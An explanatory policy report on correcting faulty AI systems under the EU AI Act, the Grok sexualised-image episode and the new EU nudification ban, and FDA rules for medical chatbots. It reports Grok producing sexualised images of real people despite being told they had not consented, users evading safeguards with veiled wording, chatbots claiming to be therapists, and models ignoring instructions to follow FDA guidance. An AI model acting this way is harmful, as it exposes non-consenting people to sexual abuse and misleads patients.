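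A provider whose system does not comply with the Act would break Article 20 if it avoided a correction to save itself a reassessment. The cost of reassessment may still influence how the provider corrects the fault.

Ferrario proposes judging whether a system is still the same by its intended function and a standard measure of its trustworthiness, which could combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one score. Small changes in the score would not trigger reassessment, but a large enough fall would. This would make decisions more consistent, but Ferrario accepts that good results in some areas could offset a temporary decline in another. A hiring tool could therefore become less fair without being reassessed.

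Ferrario also points out that the Act has no explicit test for whether two AI systems are the same, even though several companies may sell nearly identical systems under different names. If an authority finds a fault in one company's hiring tool, it may therefore have to establish separately that a reseller's version needs the same correction. Requiring providers to record which model and version each product uses would make this easier.

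### The postponement and the exemption for older systems

The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 20, do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not formally postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reporting, but these cover only high-risk systems, so they presumably have little effect until the classification rules apply.

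The rules were delayed mainly because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The Commission's classification guidelines were also late, and more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported. The Commission had proposed starting the rules some months after the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a Spanish law firm's summary, explains that Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, which will apply even if the remaining standards are late.

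The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. A company that lawfully sells one unit before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

This exemption discourages correction more than the reassessment rule does. Suppose the company releases its hiring tool in November 2027 and discovers the bias against women with career breaks a year later. Retraining the tool may count as a significant design change, in which case the company would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment. If it leaves the tool alone, it keeps the exemption. Article 20 doesn't require the company to correct the tool, because the exemption covers the whole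 Act apart from its outright bans.

The strength of this incentive depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the amendment, which explains the law but imposes no duties, refers first to a design that "remains unchanged" and then to "any significant change". Under the article itself, only a significant change ends the exemption, so replacing a sentence in the company's instructions or adding a small filter probably would not. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the conformity assessment. But an exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so this exception may be of little use to its provider.

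The exempt company has other reasons to act. Discrimination law still applies, injured people may be able to claim compensation for a defective product, and customers may refuse to buy a tool with a known bias. Many exemptions may also not last long, because companies replace generative models so often. The exemption was designed for products sold in identical units, and a provider that changes the model behind a hosted service every few months will struggle to show that the service's design has stayed the same. The incentive to leave a system unchanged is probably strongest for older, specialised software that is rarely updated, where a fault could also remain for years.

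Nobody can measure the effect before the rules apply, but lawmakers could reduce it now. They could let a company keep its exemption after a change made only to correct a documented fault, if it tests the new version and reports the results to the authority. A company that used the repair to add features or change the intended purpose would still lose the exemption.

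## Grok's sexualised images and the EU ban that followed

Until December 2026, the AI Act had no specific rule against photo editors that make people appear undressed. The EU added one after people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children on a very large scale. X and xAI, which develops Grok, announced restrictions within weeks, and reporters then tested whether the restrictions worked.

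### What happened, and what X changed

In December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok in one click. Many users asked it to put real people in revealing clothes. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Grok usually refused to make nudes but complied with these requests.

The article cites an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period in late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 3 million in 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour. The Center, a campaign group, extrapolated its figure from a sample, and the two estimates cover different periods and may define "sexualised" differently. The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children.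 This estimate is rougher, because such images made up less than 1% of the total and the sample probably contained few of them. None of these figures is a failure rate, because they leave out the requests that Grok refused.

Chan (2026) reported on 6 January, in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, that governments around the world had objected. Some demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok. After reports that Grok could sexualise pictures of minors, xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to the security company Malwarebytes.

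X first limited image editing to paying users. This probably reduced the number of sexualised images, but it didn't restrict what subscribers could make. X later blocked users worldwide from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but it blocked generating new pictures of this kind only where they were illegal. Elsewhere, users could presumably still generate them.

### The Reuters retest

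After X announced these limits, six male and three female reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February 2026. They asked Grok to alter photographs so that the people in them looked sexually provocative or humiliated. Some of the photographs showed fully clothed colleagues and friends, according to the news site TechStory. The reporters often told Grok that the person had not consented, was vulnerable or would be humiliated. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reported that they sometimes said the person was a victim of abuse.

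They ran two rounds, five days apart. Malwarebytes gives the counts.

| Round | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Grok complied less often in the second round, but these samples are too small to establish an improvement. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.10), above the conventional 5% threshold. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. Reliably detecting a fall from 82% to 67% would have taken about 140 requests in each round, by the formula given earlier for comparing two versions.

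Even a clear fall between the two rounds would have shown little about the effect of X's restrictions, because X had announced them before both rounds. Measuring that effect would have required a third round with the same requests before the announcement. Nobody can test the old version of Grok now unless xAI kept it.

The requests were also not a random sample of what people ask Grok. The reporters chose the photographs and the wording, so the 67% applies to requests like theirs, and the rate across all of Grok's users could be much lower. Each reporter probably reused phrases that came to mind easily, so the requests were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

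Still, the retest was enough to show that the correction was incomplete. Allowing for chance, the second-round results imply a failure rate above roughly one half for requests of this kind. The reporters weren't using tricks to get round a filter. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they had told Grok that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated, so a plain statement of the harm was often not enough to stop it. Such warnings may still have had some effect, since that depends on how many of the ten refused requests also included one.

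X's restrictions reduced the flood of sexualised images from Grok's public account on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters story. But the chatbot still produced them when reporters asked. A regulator who had checked only the public feed might have concluded that the restrictions had worked. They would have made little difference to the classmate in the fake nude, because the person who made the picture could still save it and send it round the school.

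### Later tests, investigations and lawsuits

In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, including images of US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were stylised and others looked like photographs, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that users had learned to replace direct requests with veiled descriptions, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

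WIRED's findings are weaker evidence about the model than the Reuters retest, because a search for existing pictures can't show how often Grok refuses a request, and some of the pictures may have predated the latest safeguards. The guides are more worrying for anyone who has to define a correction, because they suggest that xAI had blocked certain wordings but left Grok's ability to make such pictures largely intact. Some of the pictures became unavailable after WIRED contacted the company, which helps the women concerned but doesn't stop Grok from making more.

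InternetUA reports that, in preliminary findings published that June, Canada's privacy commissioner said xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate safeguards from the start. The commissioner also said there was no evidence yet that the new restrictions were effective. It seems sensible to treat an announced fix as unproven until the company shows that it works, because the company can produce that evidence much more easily than a regulator can.

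Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations in January 2026, the Commission under the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms. When the new EU ban took effect on 2 December, the Commission announced fresh enquiries to app stores and other platforms but no decision on Grok. Britain has also created offences of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on these offences. The phrase seems to refer to what a tool is claimed to do, so it would fit a website that advertises fake nudes better than a general chatbot.

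In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November. The defendants include SpaceX, now the parent company, according to Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. The states argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported. They also allege that the companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If the states can prove this, their case can rest on the companies' own design choices as well as on what users did with Grok.

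New Mexico went further and sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. According to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (Vikram, 2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the companies ignored warnings from staff. All three states still have to prove their allegations. SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok.

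### What the EU ban covers

In July 2026 the European Union added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the article that lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it, and makes no exception for consent.

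A depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, even if the setting is absurd. Point (ba) doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. An editor may also improve an existing nude picture, for example by changing its background, as long as the new version doesn't expose more or make the activity more explicit.

The ban covers the fake nude of a classmate, but many of the Grok images are probably outside it. Recital 12 of the amendment excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban therefore doesn't cover a realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if she is a real person who didn't consent. Grok mostly refused to make nudes but agreed to make pictures of people in revealing clothes. Some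 of those clothes may have been small or transparent enough for the ban to apply, but much of what caused the outcry still seems to fall outside it.

The reporters counted sexualised images, which is a wider category than images of intimate parts, so their 67% is not a failure rate under the ban. An authority using such a test would have to sort the pictures again by the legal definition, and the rate might be much lower.

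Lawmakers had reasons to limit the ban this way. They justified it as a narrow restriction on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and recital 12 protects clothes shops' virtual try-on tools, which show real customers in swimwear. A ban on every revealing picture would have needed another way to distinguish these tools from harassment. The woman in the bikini can still rely on national laws on privacy, dignity and the right to her own image, which the amendment leaves in place.

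### When a provider breaks the ban

Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban if generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. If a website advertises that it will undress anyone in a photograph, the authority can easily establish a breach without estimating a failure rate or examining the filters. A company may still offer a tool for making nude pictures of people who have agreed to them, but recital 12 calls for reliable means of collecting and proving the consent of the person shown. Having the user tick a box on that person's behalf would presumably not be enough.

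A mode that produces nudity, such as the one the American states describe, wouldn't satisfy this clause by itself, because the ban concerns pictures of identifiable people who have not consented. But it would help show that the company could foresee such pictures.

A provider with no such purpose breaks the ban only if three conditions hold:

1. The system's design, training, abilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
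2. Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

After Grok, any company that lets people edit photographs of other people can foresee requests for nudes. Whether a result is "reproducible" is harder to judge, because the system's outputs are partly random. Suppose the photo editor produces a fake nude in 1% of attempts. Someone who repeats a successful request once will almost certainly get a refusal, so the provider could argue that nobody can reproduce the result. But a tester who sends 300 similar requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one more. It makes more sense to ask whether a tester can obtain the material again with the same kind of request, since otherwise a provider could use its model's randomness as a defence.

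The condition about technical modification separates ordinary users from people who rebuild the system. Rewording a request is not a technical modification, and under recital 12 providers should prepare for foreseeable tricks of that kind. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of nude pictures is probably a significant technical modification. Many cases lie in between. For example, someone who downloads an image program may be able to remove its filter by deleting a line of code. That change is technical but takes a few seconds, and the amendment doesn't make clear whether it is significant.

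The last condition contains an unusual correction duty. On the natural reading, a provider may offer its system in the EU only if it has safeguards both against future images and against misuse that has already come to light. A company that blocks most requests but ignores reports of the rest would therefore break the ban, even though the article doesn't order providers to repair their systems after a complaint. Koever (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that for general chatbots and image generators, the ban applies only to the part of the system that produces the forbidden material. X might have to switch off Grok's image editing, for example, but could keep the text chatbot.

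A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image editor for product photographs does not break it, even if the editor once produces a nude by accident. The editor's provider, however, may be in breach. Teenagers who use an AI tool at home to make a nude image of a classmate are probably not deployers, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The ban applies to the company that supplied the tool, but any case against the teenagers has to be brought under other law.

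### How to judge whether safeguards are adequate

In recital 12, the European Union lists measures a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, detecting abusive users and giving people a way to report images. The list covers most of the fixes available to developers, and the provider can choose among them. Its choices are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material.

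The article itself uses the stricter phrase "reliably prevent". Only the article is binding, but companies could meet only the recital's version. Neither version specifies an acceptable failure rate. A regulator could reasonably accept the 0.52% failure rate of OpenAI's image tool, since the test requests were deliberately difficult. A victim's lawyer could just as reasonably object that about one in 200 attempts would still succeed, and that a determined user will make that many.

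The state of the art is a practical standard because an authority can send the same requests to several competing tools. If most refuse nearly everything and one complies half the time, the authority has a strong case without having to decide on an ideal failure rate. The comparison is less useful if all the tools have the same weakness, and Koever points out that users can also get round the blocks at OpenAI and Google. A provider with safeguards as good as theirs would meet the state of the art but would still have to demonstrate a sufficient reduction.

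Testing whether a system still produces child sexual abuse material requires trying to produce it, which is normally a crime. Recital 13 mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, as a legitimate activity, but the exception applies only where national law offers a defence. A company might therefore be free to test its fix in one member state but risk prosecution in another. When testing for sexualised images of adults, testers can avoid this problem by using photographs of consenting volunteers.

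### Open-weight models under the ban

A company that hosts its own image tool can monitor misuse as it happens, and recital 12 suggests it might have to. The maker of an open-weight model can't do this. The ban doesn't exempt open releases, but under recital 12, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. For an open-weight model, this probably means publishing a corrected version with a warning.

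According to Koever, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by other people. It feared that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Koever thinks the final rules take account of this concern. If someone removes the safeguards from an open model, the result counts as a new system, and whoever removed them is responsible for it.

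Other critics want a broader ban. In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) called in *Targeted and Ignored* for it to cover both misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that place a link to a nudification app beside a named person's biography or portrait.

The final rules work reasonably well against a business that modifies an open model and sells access to it, because the business becomes the provider. They are much less effective against a person who modifies a model at home for private use. That person has put nothing on the market and is probably not a deployer, and the original maker can argue that the change was a significant technical modification. This gap is serious because people often use modified models to make synthetic child abuse images. The criminal law on such images still applies, but the police have to find each user separately.

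### The ban as a correction duty

The table sets the ban against the six points that a correction duty has to settle.

| Point | What the ban provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Misuse that someone has observed or reported | Whether a single report is enough |
| Same defect | All realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, and all child sexual abuse material | Whether a correction has to stop every wording or only the reported one |
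| Deadline | None, since the provider needs adequate safeguards at all times | How long a provider may take after a report |
| Method, result or process | Mainly a result, with state-of-the-art methods as a yardstick and handling of reports as a process | What failure rate is low enough |
| Proof | Safeguards must work "demonstrably" | Who runs the tests, on which requests and how many |
| A fix that fails | The provider may no longer offer the system and can face a fine | Whether the provider gets a second attempt first |

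The ban's main strength is its definition of the defect. It covers a whole class of pictures, so a provider cannot comply by blocking only one photograph of one classmate. It also specifies the limits of that class in some detail, including how to treat swimwear and background colours. Few other correction duties define a bad output so clearly.

The ban sets no deadline for repairing safeguards, so on a strict reading, a system becomes illegal on the day its safeguards stop being adequate, which could be the day somebody publishes a new way around them. No company can write, test and release a filter that fast. An authority would presumably allow some time, but a provider can't know how much, and a victim can't point to a date by which the pictures must stop. Separate deadlines would help, perhaps a few days for a provisional repair and a few months for a lasting one.

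The lack of a standard for proof matters most. If the ban had applied in January, X could have pointed to its announcement, the quieter public feed and a list of new restrictions, while Reuters could have pointed to 29 successes in 43 attempts. Both would have been accurate, and Article 5 doesn't rank one kind of evidence above the other. The word "demonstrably" suggests that an announcement isn't enough. An authority could make the word more precise by publishing in advance how it will test a repair.

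### Draft guidelines and objections

The Commission may fill some of these gaps. On 2 December it published draft guidelines on the two bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The guidelines will explain how the bans apply and supplement its existing guidance on prohibited practices. Companies therefore have to comply with the bans for at least five weeks before the Commission can finalise the guidelines.

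The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With fines this large, a company should not have to guess whether its filter is "adequate". A cautious company may respond by refusing harmless requests, such as edits to a beach holiday photograph, and the ban sets no limit on wrongful refusals.

The loose wording is defensible. A fixed list of measures would soon have been out of date, and a fixed failure rate would require an agreed set of test requests, which the EU doesn't have. The wording is also clear enough for the worst cases, such as a tool that makes a fake nude for half of the people who ask, which is not reliable prevention. It is less clear for companies that already block nearly everything and want to know whether that is enough. Guidelines could help them a good deal by stating even an approximate failure rate that the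 Commission would accept.

Many of these images were already illegal, so it is also reasonable to ask whether the EU needed a new ban. According to Recital 15, the same conduct may break criminal law, and rules on data protection and online platforms apply too. Shultz and colleagues reply that the existing EU rules apply only after the harm has occurred, depend on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small sites. They add that EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove such images, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

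Their evidence comes from a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites, most of them known for deepfake pornography or leaked pictures. They linked 50 members to such material, including about one in six of the women. That count is uncertain because it includes traces of pages that may no longer exist or may never have shown a fake. The search found live manipulated pictures of eight members, all women. These cases show that existing law doesn't reliably protect even prominent politicians, but they don't show that a ban on the tools would do better.

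There is still a strong case for acting on the tools. A platform that removes a fake nude after 48 hours has complied with the American and British rules, but by then the classmate's whole school may have seen it. If a safeguard stops the tool from making the picture, nobody sees it and she has nothing to report. Existing laws on sharing such images also give a company little reason to fix its model, because it is usually the person sharing the picture who breaks the law.

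### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, is responsible. It has received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act, according to Koever. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so the classmate would not have to wait for an authority to act first.

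Grok comes under the AI Office because xAI developed both the chatbot and the model behind it, and because X is one of the largest platforms. If a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. For systems inside the largest platforms, the Office is supposed to start with the risk assessments and audits they already produce under the Digital Services Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the Office's first evidence then comes largely from the company, and a safeguard can look much better in a risk assessment than in a retest.

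The fines threaten small operators much less, because small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two maximums instead of the higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million a year could therefore pay at most €70,000. Losing access to the European market would hurt such a site more, if anyone can enforce the exclusion.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too early to judge the ban fairly, but the purpose of these sites is clear, so the definition of adequate safeguards can't be the obstacle to removing them. Many of the small sites that carry such material operate offshore, where a European authority may struggle to identify the owner or collect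 a fine.

The Commission has therefore also turned to the companies that lead users to the tools. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues would extend such duties to payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. These companies are easier to find than an anonymous website owner, and they can cut off a site's customers or income without anyone having to correct its model.

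## Medical advice from chatbots and the US test of intended use

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore starts from purpose when it regulates these devices, as the EU's AI Act does. But the FDA doesn't have to accept a company's stated purpose, and it can use what customers do with a product as evidence of what the company intended. In theory, it could treat a general chatbot as a medical device because so many people ask it for diagnoses. It hasn't done so, and commercial chatbots currently fall outside its oversight, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

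### What counts as evidence of intent

The legal test is the "objective intent" of the people responsible for a product's labelling. Under the regulation, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), the FDA can infer this intent from advertising and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. This evidence matters much more than what the managers privately intended.

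A disclaimer doesn't settle a product's intended use. When the FDA revised the regulation, it cited cases in the Federal Register (2021) where companies had denied a medical purpose and lost in court. A shop in Minnesota sold synthetic drugs as incense, labelled "not for human consumption". A jury convicted the defendants, who knew that customers took the products as drugs. In another case, a manufacturer argued that it did not intend its surgeons' gloves for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and the court ruled that they were medical devices.

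A chatbot company that tells users not to rely on its product for medical advice could lose the same argument, especially if its own records show that millions of them do. Under the regulation, if a company lawfully sells a medical device and learns that doctors also use it for something else, that knowledge alone doesn't prove that the company intended the new use. This protection probably doesn't help chatbot companies. According to the Federal Register notice, it applies only to products already legally on the market for at least one medical use. It also concerns use by health professionals, and most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom are not doctors.

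Knowledge of a use is still only one piece of evidence of intent. The Minnesota shop could hardly point to many customers who wanted incense, but a chatbot company can show that people use its product for letters, code and homework. The more uses a product has, the less any one of them shows about what its maker intended. This is the main reason the FDA would find a general chatbot harder to classify than the gloves, even though the US test is broader than the EU's.

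At a meeting of FDA advisers in 2025, the researcher William Agnew said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The regulation counts statements by a company or its representatives as evidence of intent, but it doesn't make clear whether these include text that a model generates, a question the older cases did not raise.

### The same answer from different products

Suppose someone describes a painful rash and a program answers that it is probably shingles. The legal result depends on which program it is.

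| Program | Status |
|---|---|
| General chatbot sold for any task | Outside FDA oversight in practice |
| App advertised to patients for identifying rashes | Medical device |
| Tool that gives doctors a list of likely diagnoses based on symptoms, and explains the basis for them | Not a device, if it meets four conditions |
| The same tool, if it also analyses a photograph of the rash | Medical device |

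The four conditions come from a law that Congress passed in 2016 to exclude some software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To escape regulation as a device, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, records and clinical guidelines
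3. support a health professional's decision without directing it
4. let the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software

A phone picture of a rash counts as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose. A tool that warns doctors of a possible stroke fails the last condition because the doctors have too little time to check its reasoning. Strictly speaking, a tool that names only one diagnosis fails the third condition, but under its 2026 guidance the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

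This exclusion makes sense for doctors, who can recognise a bad recommendation. Patients usually can't, so software that advises them meets the definition of a device. The general chatbot seems an odd exception, because it gives a patient the same answer as that software, with no doctor involved, yet faces the lightest rules.

There is a reasonable defence of this result, but it weakens as more people ignore chatbots' warnings against using them for health decisions. A company that advertises a rash app invites people to trust it on rashes, and a regulator can test the app for that purpose. A chatbot company makes no such promise. However, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on health information for patients, observes that the public increasingly uses general models for these decisions despite the warnings.

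The rules also reward companies for keeping their medical claims modest. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on FDA rules, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A spokesperson for the US health department told the publication that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy, disagrees and points to UpDoc's language-model function, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

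A company can also present a health feature as a wellness product. The FDA revised its guidance on these products on 6 January 2026, the same day as its guidance on decision support, without seeking public comment, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. To qualify, a product must be low-risk. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to make claims about general wellness rather than specific diseases. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personal wellness recommendations, and said this did not require an application to the FDA.

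### Telling a model to stay within the rules

A company could try to keep its model's answers within the four conditions by instructing the model to follow them. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this approach in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025). They told two popular language models, neither of which the FDA had authorised for medical use, to comply with the FDA's guidance, and presented them with a range of clinical scenarios. The models readily gave the kind of advice that only an authorised device may give.

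The models are now old, and the 2026 guidance is more lenient about single recommendations, so the same test might find fewer violations today. Even so, if a company claims its chatbot isn't a medical product because it has told the model not to act like one, a regulator should ask for test results.

However, "device-like" advice can be correct. Telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance is device-like because it is specific and urgent, but it is also the right advice. A vague list of possible causes might fit the guidance better and leave someone who is having a heart attack at home. Weissman and colleagues measured whether the models stayed within a legal boundary, not whether they would harm patients. A duty to correct device-like outputs could make a chatbot less useful in an emergency, so it would be better to define the defect medically, for example as failing to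 recognise an emergency.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA took a first step towards such definitions on 18 August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and the agency left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal for the FDA to judge the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. For example, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high-risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. The FDA would also consider realistic conversations as a whole,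 because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

Before approval, companies would test the finished product on up to ten kinds of ability, including whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its stated scope and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. The FDA would count too much caution as an error, as well as too little, so a product would do badly if it sent every patient to hospital or refused too many questions it should answer.

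These are mostly tests of behaviour, but they would apply only to software that is already a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticises the FDA for not explaining which generative AI functions count as devices. The agency lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A general chatbot could fail all ten tests without breaking a rule, because its maker doesn't have to put it through them.

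The FDA had received hundreds of comments by the autumn, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to leave software out of the framework if it doesn't meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best able to evaluate their own tools, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

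Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would protect the patient with the rash much better than the current rules do. But US law defines a device by its intended use, so either the FDA would have to argue that a chatbot company's knowledge and conduct prove a medical purpose, or Congress would have to change the law. Meanwhile, people are suing over chatbots' most serious failures, such as those involving self-harm.

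### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA has a useful way of handling corrections to the devices it does regulate. A significant change to a device can require a new application, which would make frequent updates to AI software slow and expensive. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, if it follows the plan. According to Covington, the first such plans date from 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them.

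In its 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI devices, the FDA described a hypothetical program that monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on data from real use to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If a retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. But if the maker finds that the program can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance and wants to advertise this, it needs a new review, because the plan didn't cover that claim.

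The same method could help with some faults in a general-purpose model. The table shows how a plan might work for a chatbot that sometimes fails to recognise medical emergencies.

| Part of the plan | Intensive-care alarm | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Change allowed | Retraining on new patient data | New instructions, a filter or fine-tuning |
| Test | Recorded data from patients | Conversations about emergencies and minor complaints, in many wordings |
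| Result required | Fewer false alarms, and no more missed emergencies | At most 1 emergency in 1,000 missed, and no more needless trips to hospital |
| Outside the plan | Predicting emergencies in advance | Faults of a kind that nobody listed |

By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 tests with no failures. It would know this before the first complaint, so neither side could choose an easier or harder test afterwards. A plan agreed in advance therefore settles several points that China's rules and the EU's ban leave open, including what counts as the same defect and how the company proves it has corrected the defect.

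The method fits a general model less well in other respects. The alarm has one job, so the maker can test all of it after retraining. Fine-tuning a chatbot can have side effects on any subject, and no plan can list all its uses. The company could instead compare the old and new versions on a large sample of ordinary requests. Unexpected faults are harder to plan for. The plan could include a general procedure for them, but the regulator would have to approve it without knowing which tests the company would run or what score would count as a pass.

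Device makers write these plans to avoid filing new applications. A chatbot company that doesn't need the FDA's permission lacks that incentive, so lawmakers would have to offer another, such as a longer deadline for companies that repair a fault under an approved plan.

Many medical products will also run on general models that other companies control. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, so its maker would remain responsible even if the model's developer changed the model without warning. The FDA has asked for ideas on this problem. In 2024 the consultancy Innolitics published a draft submission to the agency that proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch such changes. It now also advises device makers to negotiate contracts that fix the model version and require notice of updates.

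A fixed version keeps the medical product stable, but it also keeps any fault that the developer corrects in newer versions. A law that required developers to correct general models should therefore also require them to tell the businesses that depend on those models what changed, and to keep the old version available long enough for those businesses to test the new one. A fault dangerous enough to justify immediate withdrawal would need an exception.

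### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

A change control plan requires proof before each new version reaches patients. Utah is instead testing a system in which doctors check an AI's decisions closely at first and less often as cases accumulate. Under a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

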